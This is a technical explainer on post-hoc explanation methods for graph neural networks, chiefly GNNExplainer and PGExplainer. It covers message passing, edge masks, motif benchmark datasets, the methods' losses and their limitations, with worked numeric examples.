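# Parametric explainers for graph neural networks: PGExplainer, the locality of its explanations and the size of computation graphs

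## What does a graph neural network compute, and what counts as an explanation of it?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of objects and the links between them. Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, with atoms as the objects and bonds as the links. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including monitoring financial transactions and analysing social networks. A GNN does not explain its predictions, so researchers have built explainers, programs that pick out the part of the input graph on which a prediction depends. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented the first explainer meant for any GNN and any task.

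GNNExplainer runs a new search for every prediction it explains. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced the search with PGExplainer, a small network that is trained once and can then explain any number of predictions. PGExplainer scores each link using the GNN's vectors for individual nodes, each of which summarises only that node's surroundings. How well such local scores can explain a decision about a whole graph depends on what a GNN computes.

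### Graphs and neighbourhoods

A graph G = (V, E) consists of a set V of nodes and a set E of edges, each joining two nodes. Two matrices describe it. The feature matrix X has one row per node, listing that node's attributes (such as the element, if the node represents an atom). The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise.

The distance between two nodes is the number of edges, or hops, on the shortest path between them. The r-hop neighbourhood of a node v contains every node at distance r or less from v and all the edges between those nodes. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, write it as G<sub>v,r</sub>. In the path 1–2–3–4–5, the 1-hop neighbourhood of node 3 consists of nodes 2, 3 and 4 and the two edges between them. Its 2-hop neighbourhood is the whole path, whereas the 2-hop neighbourhood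 of node 1 contains only nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the two edges between them.

### Message passing on a path of five nodes

Most GNNs work in rounds, called message-passing layers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this one scheme, and PyG, the programming library that Fey, Sunil and colleagues (2025) describe in *PyG 2.0*, still uses it as its general template. Write $h_i^l$ for the vector of node i after layer l, and let $h_i^0$ be the node's row in the feature matrix. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, layer l then computes

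$$m_{ij}^l = \text{Message}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}), \quad m_i^l = \text{Aggregate}(\{m_{ij}^l : j \in N_i\}), \quad h_i^l = \text{Update}(m_i^l, h_i^{l-1}),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of node i. So each edge carries a message, each node merges the messages that arrive, and the merged message changes the node's own vector. After the last layer, number L, the vector $z_i = h_i^L$ is the node embedding of node i.

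The layer in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), for example, adds up the neighbours' vectors, adds the node's own vector multiplied by 1 + ε, and passes the total through a small neural network. If ε is zero and the small network is left out, the layer adds each node's number to the numbers of its neighbours. If the five nodes on the path have the features 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each digit in a later result shows how many times one node has contributed to it.

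| Node | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 122 |
| 2 | 10 | 111 | 1,232 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,110 | 12,321 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 11,100 | 23,210 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 22,100 |

In the first layer, node 3 receives the messages 10 and 1,000 from its two neighbours. These sum to 1,010, and the update adds the node's own 100 to give 1,110. In the second layer, the same neighbours send 111 and 11,100, which sum to 11,211, and adding 1,110 gives 12,321. Read from right to left, the digits show that node 1 has contributed once, node 2 twice, node 3 three times, node 4 twice and node 5 once. Node 1 contributes even though no edge joins it to node 3, because its value reached node 2 in the first layer and was passed on to node 3 in the second.

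Node 1's final value, 122, does not depend on the features of nodes 4 and 5, because they are three and four hops away and two layers carry a feature at most two hops. More generally, Xu and colleagues state that after k layers, a node's vector captures its k-hop neighbourhood.

The numbers in a trained GNN are much harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues use three layers with 20 numbers per node, and each layer applies learned weights and a non-linear function. The choice of aggregation also determines which information is kept. If one node has a single neighbour with the value 1 and another has two such neighbours, their sums differ (1 and 2), but the mean and the maximum are 1 for both. An embedding can therefore lose information about nearby nodes, even though it is computed from them.

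### From embeddings to a prediction

In node classification, the GNN predicts a label for each node, such as the role of an account in a payment network. A final classifier predicts the label of node v from $z_v$ alone. On the path, the predicted label of node 1 depends on the number 122, and changing the feature of node 5 cannot affect it. Ying and colleagues build their method on this fact. They call the part of the graph used to compute $z_v$ the computation graph of v, and an explainer for node v can ignore everything outside it.

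In graph classification, the whole graph has one label, for example "mutagenic". The GNN computes all the node embeddings and then pools them into a single vector, a step called the readout. A classifier predicts the label from that vector. If the readout is a sum, the result for the path is 58,985. If the feature of node 5 drops from 10,000 to 0, the embeddings of nodes 1 and 2 do not change, but the sum falls to 8,985.

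Luo and colleagues instead take the maximum separately for each of the 20 numbers. On the path, this readout would return 23,210, the value of node 4. Node 1 is too far away to affect that value, and small changes to its feature don't change the result. But raising node 1's feature to 100,000 increases node 2's value to 201,230, which becomes the new maximum. So even with this readout, a distant node can change the prediction without changing node 4's embedding.

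An explainer that works from node embeddings therefore needs very different information for node classification and graph classification. A node's embedding contains everything the classifier uses to classify that node. To classify a graph, however, the classifier uses a combination of embeddings, and if the graph is wide compared with the number of GNN layers, no single embedding covers the whole graph.

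### Subgraphs and edge masks

A post-hoc explanation accounts for the output of a trained GNN without changing it. Some GNNs produce explanations as part of the prediction, but PGExplainer does not need such a model. Huang and colleagues define the task for a single prediction as finding a subgraph G* of the input graph G that can explain f(G), where f is the trained model. The function that maps G to G* is the explanation function.

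An edge mask represents an explanation as a matrix M with one weight per edge. Multiplying M entry by entry with A gives the adjacency matrix of the explanation. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, so it selects a subgraph, while a soft mask allows any weight from 0 to 1. In PyG, Fey and colleagues apply such weights to the messages in every layer.

On the path, removing the edge between nodes 2 and 3 with a hard mask changes the embedding of node 3 from 12,321 to 12,200. A soft mask that gives this edge a weight of 0.5 produces 12,235.5, which is less than halfway back to 12,321, because one contribution crosses the edge twice. The feature of node 3 goes to node 2 and returns, so the mask halves this contribution twice, leaving a quarter of it.

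People usually want to see a subgraph, so a soft mask needs a cut-off. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) consider keeping the k edges with the highest weights, keeping all edges with weights above a threshold, or dropping a fixed share of the edges. They choose the top k because it limits the explanation's size however large the graph is.

The criteria for a subgraph to "explain" a prediction are less settled. Amara and colleagues distinguish sufficient explanations, which preserve the prediction when the GNN receives nothing else, from necessary ones, whose removal changes the prediction. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, if a molecule contains two nitro groups and the GNN needs only one to predict "mutagenic", either group is sufficient and neither is necessary.

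The shape of a good explanation also depends on the task. For a node's prediction, Ying and colleagues expect a small connected subgraph, since a disconnected edge cannot pass messages to that node. They note that this doesn't hold for graph classification, where the readout can combine evidence from separate parts of the graph. Some methods require a connected subgraph anyway, such as *SliceGX* (2025), which explains GNNs layer by layer. This may well suit users in chemistry, since a functional group is a connected piece of a molecule.

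### The model's behaviour and the cause of the label

Someone who asks why a molecule received the label "mutagenic" may want to learn about chemistry or about the GNN. Amara and colleagues call the first explaining the phenomenon, where the target is the true label, and the second explaining the model, where the target is the label the GNN predicted. Ying and colleagues note that their method can work with either label.

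The difference is clear when the GNN makes a mistake. The model that Luo and colleagues trained on molecules is right for 87% of the test set. For the other 13%, a faithful explanation has to show what misled the model rather than the chemically correct substructure.

The same problem is harder to see when predictions are correct, because a model can predict the right label without relying on its cause. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that comparing an explanation with the known cause of the label is incorrect when the model does not rely on that cause. Suppose nitro groups make molecules mutagenic, and in some dataset the molecules with a nitro group are exactly those with a chlorine atom. A model that detects only chlorine then gets every label right, and an explanation that highlights the nitro group misdescribes the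 model. Nerini and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be judged only against the model's behaviour, and they evaluate explainers without any reference answer.

That seems right as a definition of a post-hoc explanation, but it is harder to test because nobody has a list of the edges that a trained GNN uses. Most published comparisons of PGExplainer with other methods therefore use graphs for which the cause of the label is known, and assume that the GNN has learned it.

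### Six datasets and a score

In these datasets the cause is a motif, a small fixed subgraph whose presence determines the label. Ying and colleagues built four of the datasets for node classification by attaching motifs to random nodes of a larger base graph. Luo and colleagues used these four and added BA-2motifs for graph classification. The sixth dataset, MUTAG, consists of real molecules labeled for their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Luo and colleagues report the sizes below.

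| Dataset | GNN classifies | Base | Motif | Graphs | Nodes | Edges | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | nodes | random graph, 300 nodes | five-node house | 1 | 700 | 4,110 | 4 |
| BA-Community | nodes | two BA-Shapes graphs | five-node house | 1 | 1,400 | 8,920 | 8 |
| Tree-Cycles | nodes | binary tree | six-node cycle | 1 | 871 | 1,950 | 2 |
| Tree-Grid | nodes | binary tree | 3-by-3 grid | 1 | 1,231 | 3,410 | 2 |
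| BA-2motifs | graphs | random graphs | house or five-node cycle | 1,000 | 25,000 | 51,392 | 2 |
| MUTAG | graphs | molecules | NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> groups | 4,337 | 131,488 | 266,894 | 2 |

"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a way to generate random graphs in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. A house is a square with a triangle on top. In BA-Shapes, the four labels are for nodes at the top, middle or bottom of a house and nodes outside any house. The nodes have no informative features, so the GNN can use only the graph's structure, and random extra edges add noise. BA-Community adds features that differ between its two halves, and each label combines a node's role with its half. In BA-2motifs, half of the graphs contain a house and the other half a cycle, and the GNN has to classify each graph by which of the two it contains.

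Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Luo and colleagues write that BA-2motifs has 800 graphs, but their table lists 1,000. They also describe 80 cycles in Tree-Cycles, but 511 of its 871 nodes belong to the base tree, which leaves enough for only 60 cycles. The edge counts appear to count each edge twice, once in each direction, since an average MUTAG molecule of 30 atoms could hardly have 62 bonds.

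MUTAG is the least clear-cut of the six datasets because nobody planted its motifs. Ying and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it highlights a carbon ring along with an NH<sub>2</sub> or NO<sub>2</sub> group. Luo and colleagues object that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they count only the NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> groups as motifs. Non-mutagenic molecules have no motif under this definition, and Luo and colleagues leave them out of the scoring. A mutagenic molecule may also contain several of these groups, while a BA-2motifs graph has exactly one motif.

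Both teams score an explainer on how well it sorts edges. Edges inside a motif are positives, all others are negatives, and the mask weights rank them. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other edge. Suppose two motif edges have weights 0.9 and 0.4, and two other edges have weights 0.6 and 0.1. The motif edge has the higher weight in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random weights score 0.5 on average.

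The AUC depends only on the order of the edge weights, so halving every weight leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't measure whether the top-ranked edges form a connected subgraph. A low AUC can mean either that the explainer missed what the GNN relies on or that the GNN relies on something other than the motif.

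## How is a mask learned for a single prediction?

GNNExplainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce that prediction. Ying and colleagues state this goal in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For each possible label c, the GNN outputs a probability P(Y = c), and the entropy of the output is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_c P(Y=c)\,\log P(Y=c).$$

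Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1, and highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33.

### The objective

The explanation is the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that maximises the mutual information

$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

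The last term, the conditional entropy, is the entropy of the output when the GNN receives only the subgraph. H(Y) is the same for every candidate subgraph because the GNN's weights stay fixed, so maximising the mutual information means minimising the conditional entropy. Ying and colleagues also limit the size of the subgraph, since nothing else in the objective favours a small one.

They write that this in effect maximises the probability of the predicted label, but entropy doesn't depend on which label is most likely. If a subgraph leads the GNN to give the wrong label a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.33, the same as if it had given 0.9 to the original label. The version that GNNExplainer runs avoids this by minimising the cross-entropy, −log P(Y = y), where y is the label to explain. The loss is then 0.11 if y has a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

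With either loss, checking every subgraph is infeasible. Each edge can be kept or removed, so a graph with m edges has 2<sup>m</sup> subsets of edges, and each subset needs its own pass through the GNN. An average MUTAG molecule has about 31 bonds, which gives more than two billion subsets.

### From subgraphs to weights

Ying and colleagues replace the hard mask with a soft one and treat each edge's weight as the probability that a random subgraph includes that edge, independently of the others. They then look for the weights that minimise the average conditional entropy of these random subgraphs.

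The average is no easier to compute. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, point out that an exact calculation again takes on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> runs of the GNN. Ying and colleagues therefore average the subgraphs instead of the outputs. The average subgraph is simply the input graph with its edge weights, and the GNN can process it in one pass:

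$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid G = G_S)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; H\big(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}[G_S]\big).$$

This step relies on convexity. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at the average input is no greater than the average of its values. Ying and colleagues call the new quantity an upper bound on the old one, but under their assumption it is a lower bound, and Chen and colleagues give the inequality in that direction. The mistake matters because minimizing a lower bound, unlike minimizing an upper bound, doesn't guarantee a low value for the original quantity.

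Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks. They found experimentally, however, that minimising the new quantity with some added penalties often led to a local minimum that corresponded to a good explanation. They also report that GNNExplainer outperformed the alternatives by 17.1% on average on the synthetic node-classification datasets. This result is evidence for the method as a whole, but not for the accuracy of the step that assumes convexity.

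The path of five nodes shows this error. A weight of 0.5 on the edge between nodes 2 and 3 gave node 3 an embedding of 12,235.5, because the contribution that crosses the edge twice shrank to a quarter. A random subgraph that includes the edge half of the time keeps half of that contribution on average, so the average embedding is higher, 12,260.5. Chen and colleagues prove that the two calculations do not agree in general for a linear GNN with more than one layer. They study GNNs that learn to select a subgraph and classify at the same time, but those models use the same shortcut.

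The difference disappears if every weight is 0 or 1, because only one subgraph is then possible. This is a reason to push the weights towards those two values in GNNExplainer, in addition to making the mask easier to read.

### The loss and its penalties

Gradient descent works most easily on numbers that can take any value, so GNNExplainer does not adjust the weights directly. It stores a matrix M of unrestricted numbers and computes the weights with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. Multiplying σ(M) entry by entry with the adjacency matrix gives the weighted graph. Writing $\omega_e$ for the weight of edge e and |E| for the number of edges, the full loss in the form now in common use is

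$$-\log P(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{e} \omega_e \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{e} \big[-\omega_e \log \omega_e - (1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big],$$

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication.

The second term is the size penalty. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) identifies it as the ℓ1 norm of the mask, a standard way to push many values to zero. Ying and colleagues set α to 0.005, so keeping an edge at full weight adds 0.005 to the loss. If the edge raises the probability of the label from 0.95 to 0.96, it lowers the first term by about 0.010, and keeping it reduces the loss overall. If the probability rises only from 0.990 to 0.992, the first term falls by only 0.002, and the loss is lower without the edge. In a molecule with two nitro groups, either of which is enough for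 a confident prediction, the penalty favours dropping one of them.

The third term, the entropy penalty, depends on the entropy of the mask, not the uncertainty of the prediction. Each edge adds most to the penalty at a weight of 0.5 and nothing at 0 or 1. The slope is zero at exactly 0.5, so the penalty doesn't push the weight in either direction there. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that because weights start at 0.5 on average, the other two terms typically decide the direction of the first step, and the entropy penalty then speeds up movement in that direction.

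The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric (PyG) uses α = 0.005 and β = 1 by default. Because the size penalty is a sum and the entropy penalty is a mean, their balance depends on the number of edges. At a weight of 0.9, the size penalty pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.005, whatever the graph's size. The entropy penalty pushes it up with a strength of 2.2/|E|, which is 0.044 for a graph with 50 edges but 0.0022 for one with 1,000. The same settings can therefore drive a weight of 0.9 towards 1 in a small graph and down in a large one.

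GNNExplainer can also learn a second mask, for node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn at random from those that occur in the data. Multiplying a feature by zero would be a poor test of its importance, because a feature whose value is already zero would not change even if the GNN relied on it.

### Optimisation and the final threshold

The search starts from random numbers in M. For a graph of 30 nodes, PyTorch Geometric draws them with a standard deviation of 0.26, so about two-thirds of the weights start between 0.44 and 0.56. Each step then has three parts:

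1. Run the GNN on the weighted graph and compute the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each entry of M.
3. Move every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

After the first step, PyTorch Geometric also excludes edges from the mask if their weights have no effect on the prediction.

Ying and colleagues run 100 to 300 steps, and PyTorch Geometric runs 100 by default. Both use Adam, a form of gradient descent that typically changes each entry by no more than about the learning rate per step. At PyTorch Geometric's default learning rate of 0.01, an entry can move by about 1 over 100 steps, which takes a weight from 0.5 to roughly 0.27 or 0.73. With these defaults, the mask is closer to a ranking of the edges than to a clear division into zeros and ones, despite the entropy penalty.

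Ying and colleagues turn the ranking into a subgraph by finding the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size. They keep the connected piece that contains the node when explaining a node's prediction, and the largest connected piece when explaining a graph's prediction. On the synthetic datasets, they set the size to that of the true motif, which somebody explaining an unfamiliar GNN would not know. The AUC doesn't require a chosen size because it is computed from the ranking without a threshold.

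### Which edges receive high weights

He and colleagues worked out what the mask converges to in a simple case. Their GNN has one linear layer that adds up the contributions of a node's neighbours, and a sigmoid turns the total into the probability of one of two labels. For example, the GNN might predict whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, with each red neighbour contributing +1, each blue one −1 and each grey one 0. A node with three red neighbours, one blue and two grey has a total of 2, so the probability of "red" is 0.88.

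In this GNN, the gradient of the total with respect to an edge's weight equals the neighbour's contribution. He and colleagues prove that the mutual information is highest when the subgraph consists of exactly the edges with a positive gradient. In the example, these are the three edges to red neighbours. Dropping the edge to the blue neighbour raises the total to 3 and the probability to 0.95, so the GNN's prediction is more confident on the best explanation than on the whole graph.

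The edges to grey neighbours do not affect the prediction, and without penalties their weights would stay close to their random starting values. The size penalty pushes these weights to zero. The weight of the blue neighbour's edge also ends up at zero, even though the blue neighbour lowers the probability of "red" from 0.95 to 0.88. The finished mask therefore does not distinguish evidence against the prediction from edges that are irrelevant to it.

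He and colleagues tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with those of a much simpler baseline, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a weight of 1 if its gradient is positive (here, above 0.001) and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means that two masks are proportional to each other and 0 means that they have no edge in common. The researchers had raised GNNExplainer's learning rate to 0.5 to make sure that it converged, and had also switched off the entropy penalty.

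To recover the missing negative evidence, GNNExplainer can be run again with the target label reversed. With "blue" as the target, it keeps the edge to the blue neighbour and drops the edges to the red ones. Subtracting the second mask from the first gives positive weights to evidence for the prediction, negative weights to evidence against it and weights near zero to irrelevant edges. These weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the edge gradients, so for this GNN two full searches recover approximately what a single gradient calculation provides.

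The remedy is less straightforward with more than two labels, because no label has a single opposite. When He and colleagues added green nodes and a third label, even the edge gradients no longer marked neighbours of other colours as negative evidence. A GNN with three labels can learn separate positive evidence for each label without learning that a blue neighbour counts against "red".

### Deeper networks and changing signs

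In a GNN with several layers, the gradient for an edge can change with the edge's weight. For these networks, He and colleagues consider one edge at a time and again assume two labels. They prove that the best weight is 1 if the gradient of the GNN's output for the predicted label is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient is negative at every weight. The result does not apply if the gradient changes sign within that range.

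A small alteration to the path makes the gradient's sign depend on the edge's weight. Suppose node 1 has the feature 0, node 2 has −30 and node 3 still has 100, and a higher value at node 3 favours the predicted label. An edge of weight w between nodes 2 and 3 then adds −60w + 100w² to node 3's embedding after two layers. The full edge adds 40, so keeping it is better than removing it. But the gradient is negative for weights below 0.3 and positive above. Ignoring the penalties, a search that starts at 0.5 moves towards 1, while one that starts at 0.2 moves towards 0 and drops a useful edge.

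He and colleagues measured how often this happens by varying each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. They tested three popular GNN architectures with one to five layers, on five datasets for node classification and three for graph classification. In node classification, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, and this percentage rose slightly as the networks became more non-linear. In graph classification, almost all edges changed sign. The condition for the theoretical result therefore usually holds when explaining nodes but almost never when explaining whole graphs. The task may not be the only cause of this difference, since the graph classifiers also used mean pooling and layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors between layers).

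GNNExplainer's masks can still resemble the simple baseline. On Infection, a synthetic task where a four-layer GNN predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, their average cosine similarity with Positive Gradients was 0.847. That figure is harder to interpret than the 0.998, because two masks without negative weights can be similar by default. If 72% of the edges had positive gradients, a mask with the same weight on every edge would score 0.85. He and colleagues include a uniform mask and a random one in their comparisons. For graph classification, they suggest that the resemblance persists because most gradients that change sign are positive at full weight and negative at low weight, and the penalties push weights towards 0 or 1 anyway.

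If the outcome depends on the starting point, separate runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) reports running GNNExplainer five times on each of five graph-classification datasets. On average, two runs differed on 37% of the explanation's edges for graphs with a planted house, and on 77% for molecules whose label depends on fluoride and carbonyl groups. These figures are evidence against the claim that the search reliably finds good local minima, but they may overstate the problem. The paper's setup lists only 20 training epochs for its explainers, at a learning rate of 0.01. If those settings also applied to this test, each entry of M could move by only about 0.2, less than the usual random spread of the starting values in graphs this small. The runs would then differ mainly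 because training was too short to overcome their different starting values.

Some disagreement is also legitimate, since a molecule with two nitro groups can have two equally good explanations. How well the search goes also depends on the GNN. Spinelli and colleagues trained GNNs to be easy to explain, and GNNExplainer's loss on them was lower at both the start and the end of the search. Each new prediction still needs its own search, with another hundred or more passes through the GNN.

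## How does PGExplainer explain many predictions with one network?

PGExplainer replaces these separate searches with one training run. A small neural network calculates a number for each edge from node embeddings, and training adjusts the network's weights rather than each number directly.

### A random graph with independent edges

Luo and colleagues keep GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective and its random subgraphs, in which each edge (i, j) appears independently with some probability $\theta_{ij}$. The probability of drawing a particular subgraph $G_s$ is then

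$$P(G_s) = \prod_{(i,j)\in G_s}\theta_{ij}\prod_{(i,j)\notin G_s}(1-\theta_{ij}).$$

Independence limits what such a random graph can describe. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, each with two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and either group is enough for the prediction "mutagenic". Independent edges can't express the natural description, "one group or the other". If each of the four bonds has a probability of 0.5, a random subgraph contains at least one complete group only 44% of the time. A reviewer of the paper by Luo and colleagues for the machine learning conference NeurIPS called independence a strong assumption and asked which kinds of graph the method would suit best and worst. The reviewer later noted that the authors' reply did not address this question.

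However, the assumption applies only to the random draws. The two bonds of a nitro group share a nitrogen atom, so their scores depend partly on the same embedding, and the network can learn to score both bonds highly.

### Binary concrete sampling

Training requires knowing how a small change in an edge's probability affects the loss. An ordinary random draw does not provide this, because the edge is either in or out, and a slightly higher probability usually leaves the outcome unchanged. PGExplainer therefore uses the binary concrete distribution, a soft version of a coin toss that Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, define. Each edge has a score $\omega_{ij}$, which can be any number (in GNNExplainer's loss, ω stood for the weight itself). With a random number ε between 0 and 1, the edge's weight in the sampled graph is

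$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a positive setting called the temperature. An edge with a score of 2 can receive the following weights:

| Noise ε | Temperature 5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1 |

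For an edge with a score of 2, the two logarithms cancel when the noise ε is 0.5, so the weight is σ(2/5) = 0.60 at temperature 5 and σ(2/2) = 0.73 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the weight goes to 1 if the numerator is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The numerator is positive for this edge when ε is above 0.12, so the edge appears with probability 0.88. In general, this limiting probability is $\theta_{ij} = \sigma(\omega_{ij})$. Lowering the temperature moves the weight further from 0.5 but doesn't change the probability that it exceeds 0.5.

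The slope of the weight with respect to the score is $\hat e_{ij}(1-\hat e_{ij})/\tau$. For a score of 2 and noise of 0.5, this is 0.048 at temperature 5 and 0.098 at temperature 2, but only about 0.00000002 at temperature 0.1. At very low temperatures, the slope is therefore so close to zero in many draws that gradient descent gets almost no signal from them. Luo and colleagues found that relatively high temperatures worked well.

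A drawback of high temperatures is that the GNN processes blurred graphs rather than subgraphs. PGExplainer averages the loss over many sampled graphs, whereas GNNExplainer computes the loss of one average graph. If the samples were real subgraphs, PGExplainer would avoid GNNExplainer's convexity assumption. Suppose that, in the path of five nodes, the edge between nodes 2 and 3 has a score of 0, and therefore a limiting probability of 0.5. Real random subgraphs give node 3 an average embedding of 12,260.5, and the single average graph gives it 12,235.5. Binary concrete samples give an average of 12,236.3 at temperature 5 and 12,239.0 at temperature 2. In this example, sampling at the temperatures PGExplainer uses gives nearly the same embedding as GNNExplainer's average graph, so it does little to avoid the assumption.

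The noise may still help the search. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, a journal version of the paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) narrowed the range of ε step by step until it was always 0.5. Noise consistently improved the explanations on MUTAG, and they report that a reduced amount of noise improved them on Tree-Cycles.

### From embeddings to edge scores

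For graph classification, the score of an edge is

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j]),$$

where $[z_i; z_j]$ is the two endpoint embeddings joined into one list, and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, here with weights Ψ. The same weights score every edge of every graph. Luo and colleagues use embeddings of 20 numbers and a hidden layer of 64 units, so the network has 40 inputs and 2,689 adjustable weights, however large the graphs are. (They list the output layer as having 20 inputs, which must be a slip, because the hidden layer has 64 outputs.)

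For node classification, the network also receives the embedding of the node v whose prediction it explains:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j; z_v]).$$

An edge can matter for one node's prediction but not for another's, and $z_v$ lets the network score it differently in each case. The extra embedding raises the number of inputs to 60 and the number of weights to 3,969.

The GNN computes the embeddings on the unmasked graph, so the score of one edge cannot depend on whether another edge is in the explanation. If two nitro groups have similar surroundings, their bonds receive similar scores, and PGExplainer tends to keep both groups or neither. GNNExplainer's size penalty, by contrast, can remove one of them. Luo and colleagues show a molecule that fits this pattern. PGExplainer highlighted both NO<sub>2</sub> groups, while GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and part of one NO<sub>2</sub>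 group.

The network also cannot separate edges whose endpoints have the same embeddings. This can easily happen in GNNs whose last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, because many nodes may then have all-zero embeddings. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such GNNs, each with weights set by hand to detect one chemical motif. On most motifs, PGExplainer ranked the atoms little better than random. GNNExplainer, which does not use embeddings, also did badly, so uninformative embeddings are at most part of the reason.

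### The loss

For each training instance i, PGExplainer draws K weighted graphs and runs the GNN on each of them. It then compares the outputs with the GNN's output for the original graph:

$$\min_\Psi\; -\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c} P(Y=c \mid G_o^{(i)})\,\log P(Y=c \mid \hat G_s^{(i,k)}),$$

where c runs over the labels, $G_o^{(i)}$ is the original graph and $\hat G_s^{(i,k)}$ is the k-th sample. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that an average over random samples replaces an exact average over all possible graphs. Luo and colleagues do not list the value of K among their settings.

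PGExplainer's loss is lowest when the explanation reproduces the GNN's original confidence. GNNExplainer's loss depends only on the probability of the label to explain, and falls whenever that label becomes more probable. Suppose the GNN gives two labels the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on the original graph. PGExplainer's loss is then 0.33 for a sample with the same probabilities, 0.36 for one with 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.47 for one with 0.99 and 0.01.

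This doesn't necessarily preserve evidence against the prediction. For example, the earlier GNN, which subtracts the number of blue neighbours from the number of red ones, gives a total of 2 for a node with three red neighbours, one blue and two grey. Keeping only the red and blue edges preserves that total, but so does keeping just two red edges. A size penalty favours the smaller explanation, which omits both the blue neighbour and a red one that the GNN had counted.

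### Training step by step

For graph classification, the training algorithm that Luo and colleagues give is as follows:

1. Run the trained GNN on every training graph once, and store the node embeddings and the output probabilities.
2. In each epoch (one pass through the training graphs), take a graph and compute the score of every edge from the stored embeddings.
3. Draw noise for every edge and convert the scores into weights. Do this K times.
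4. Run the GNN on each of the K weighted graphs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other graphs.
6. Compute the loss over all graphs and update Ψ by backpropagation. The GNN's own weights stay fixed.
7. Start the next epoch.

For node classification, the algorithm first extracts the computation graph of each node v, which is its L-hop neighbourhood. It runs the GNN on this subgraph alone, scores the edges with $z_v$ as a third input, and compares predictions for v only. The extraction leaves $z_v$ unchanged but changes the embeddings of nodes near the boundary. On the path with two layers, the computation graph of node 1 contains only nodes 1, 2 and 3. Node 1 still has the embedding 122, but node 3 has 221 instead of 12,321, because node 4 is missing. So the explainer can receive different embeddings for the same node, depending on which node's prediction it is explaining.

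The published pseudocode is somewhat hard to follow. A reviewer of Luo and colleagues' paper pointed out that its loop uses i for the node to explain, while the scoring formula uses v for that node and i for an endpoint of an edge.

Explaining a new prediction takes one run of the GNN to obtain the embeddings and one run of the small network per edge. No noise is needed at this stage because the scores already rank the edges, and the top k edges form the explanation. This makes explanation up to 108 times faster than with GNNExplainer in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

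### Settings and penalties

Luo and colleagues explain their three-layer GNNs by training PGExplainer for 30 epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.003. The pseudocode updates the weights once per epoch, so there are only 30 updates, and each weight typically moves by at most about 0.09.

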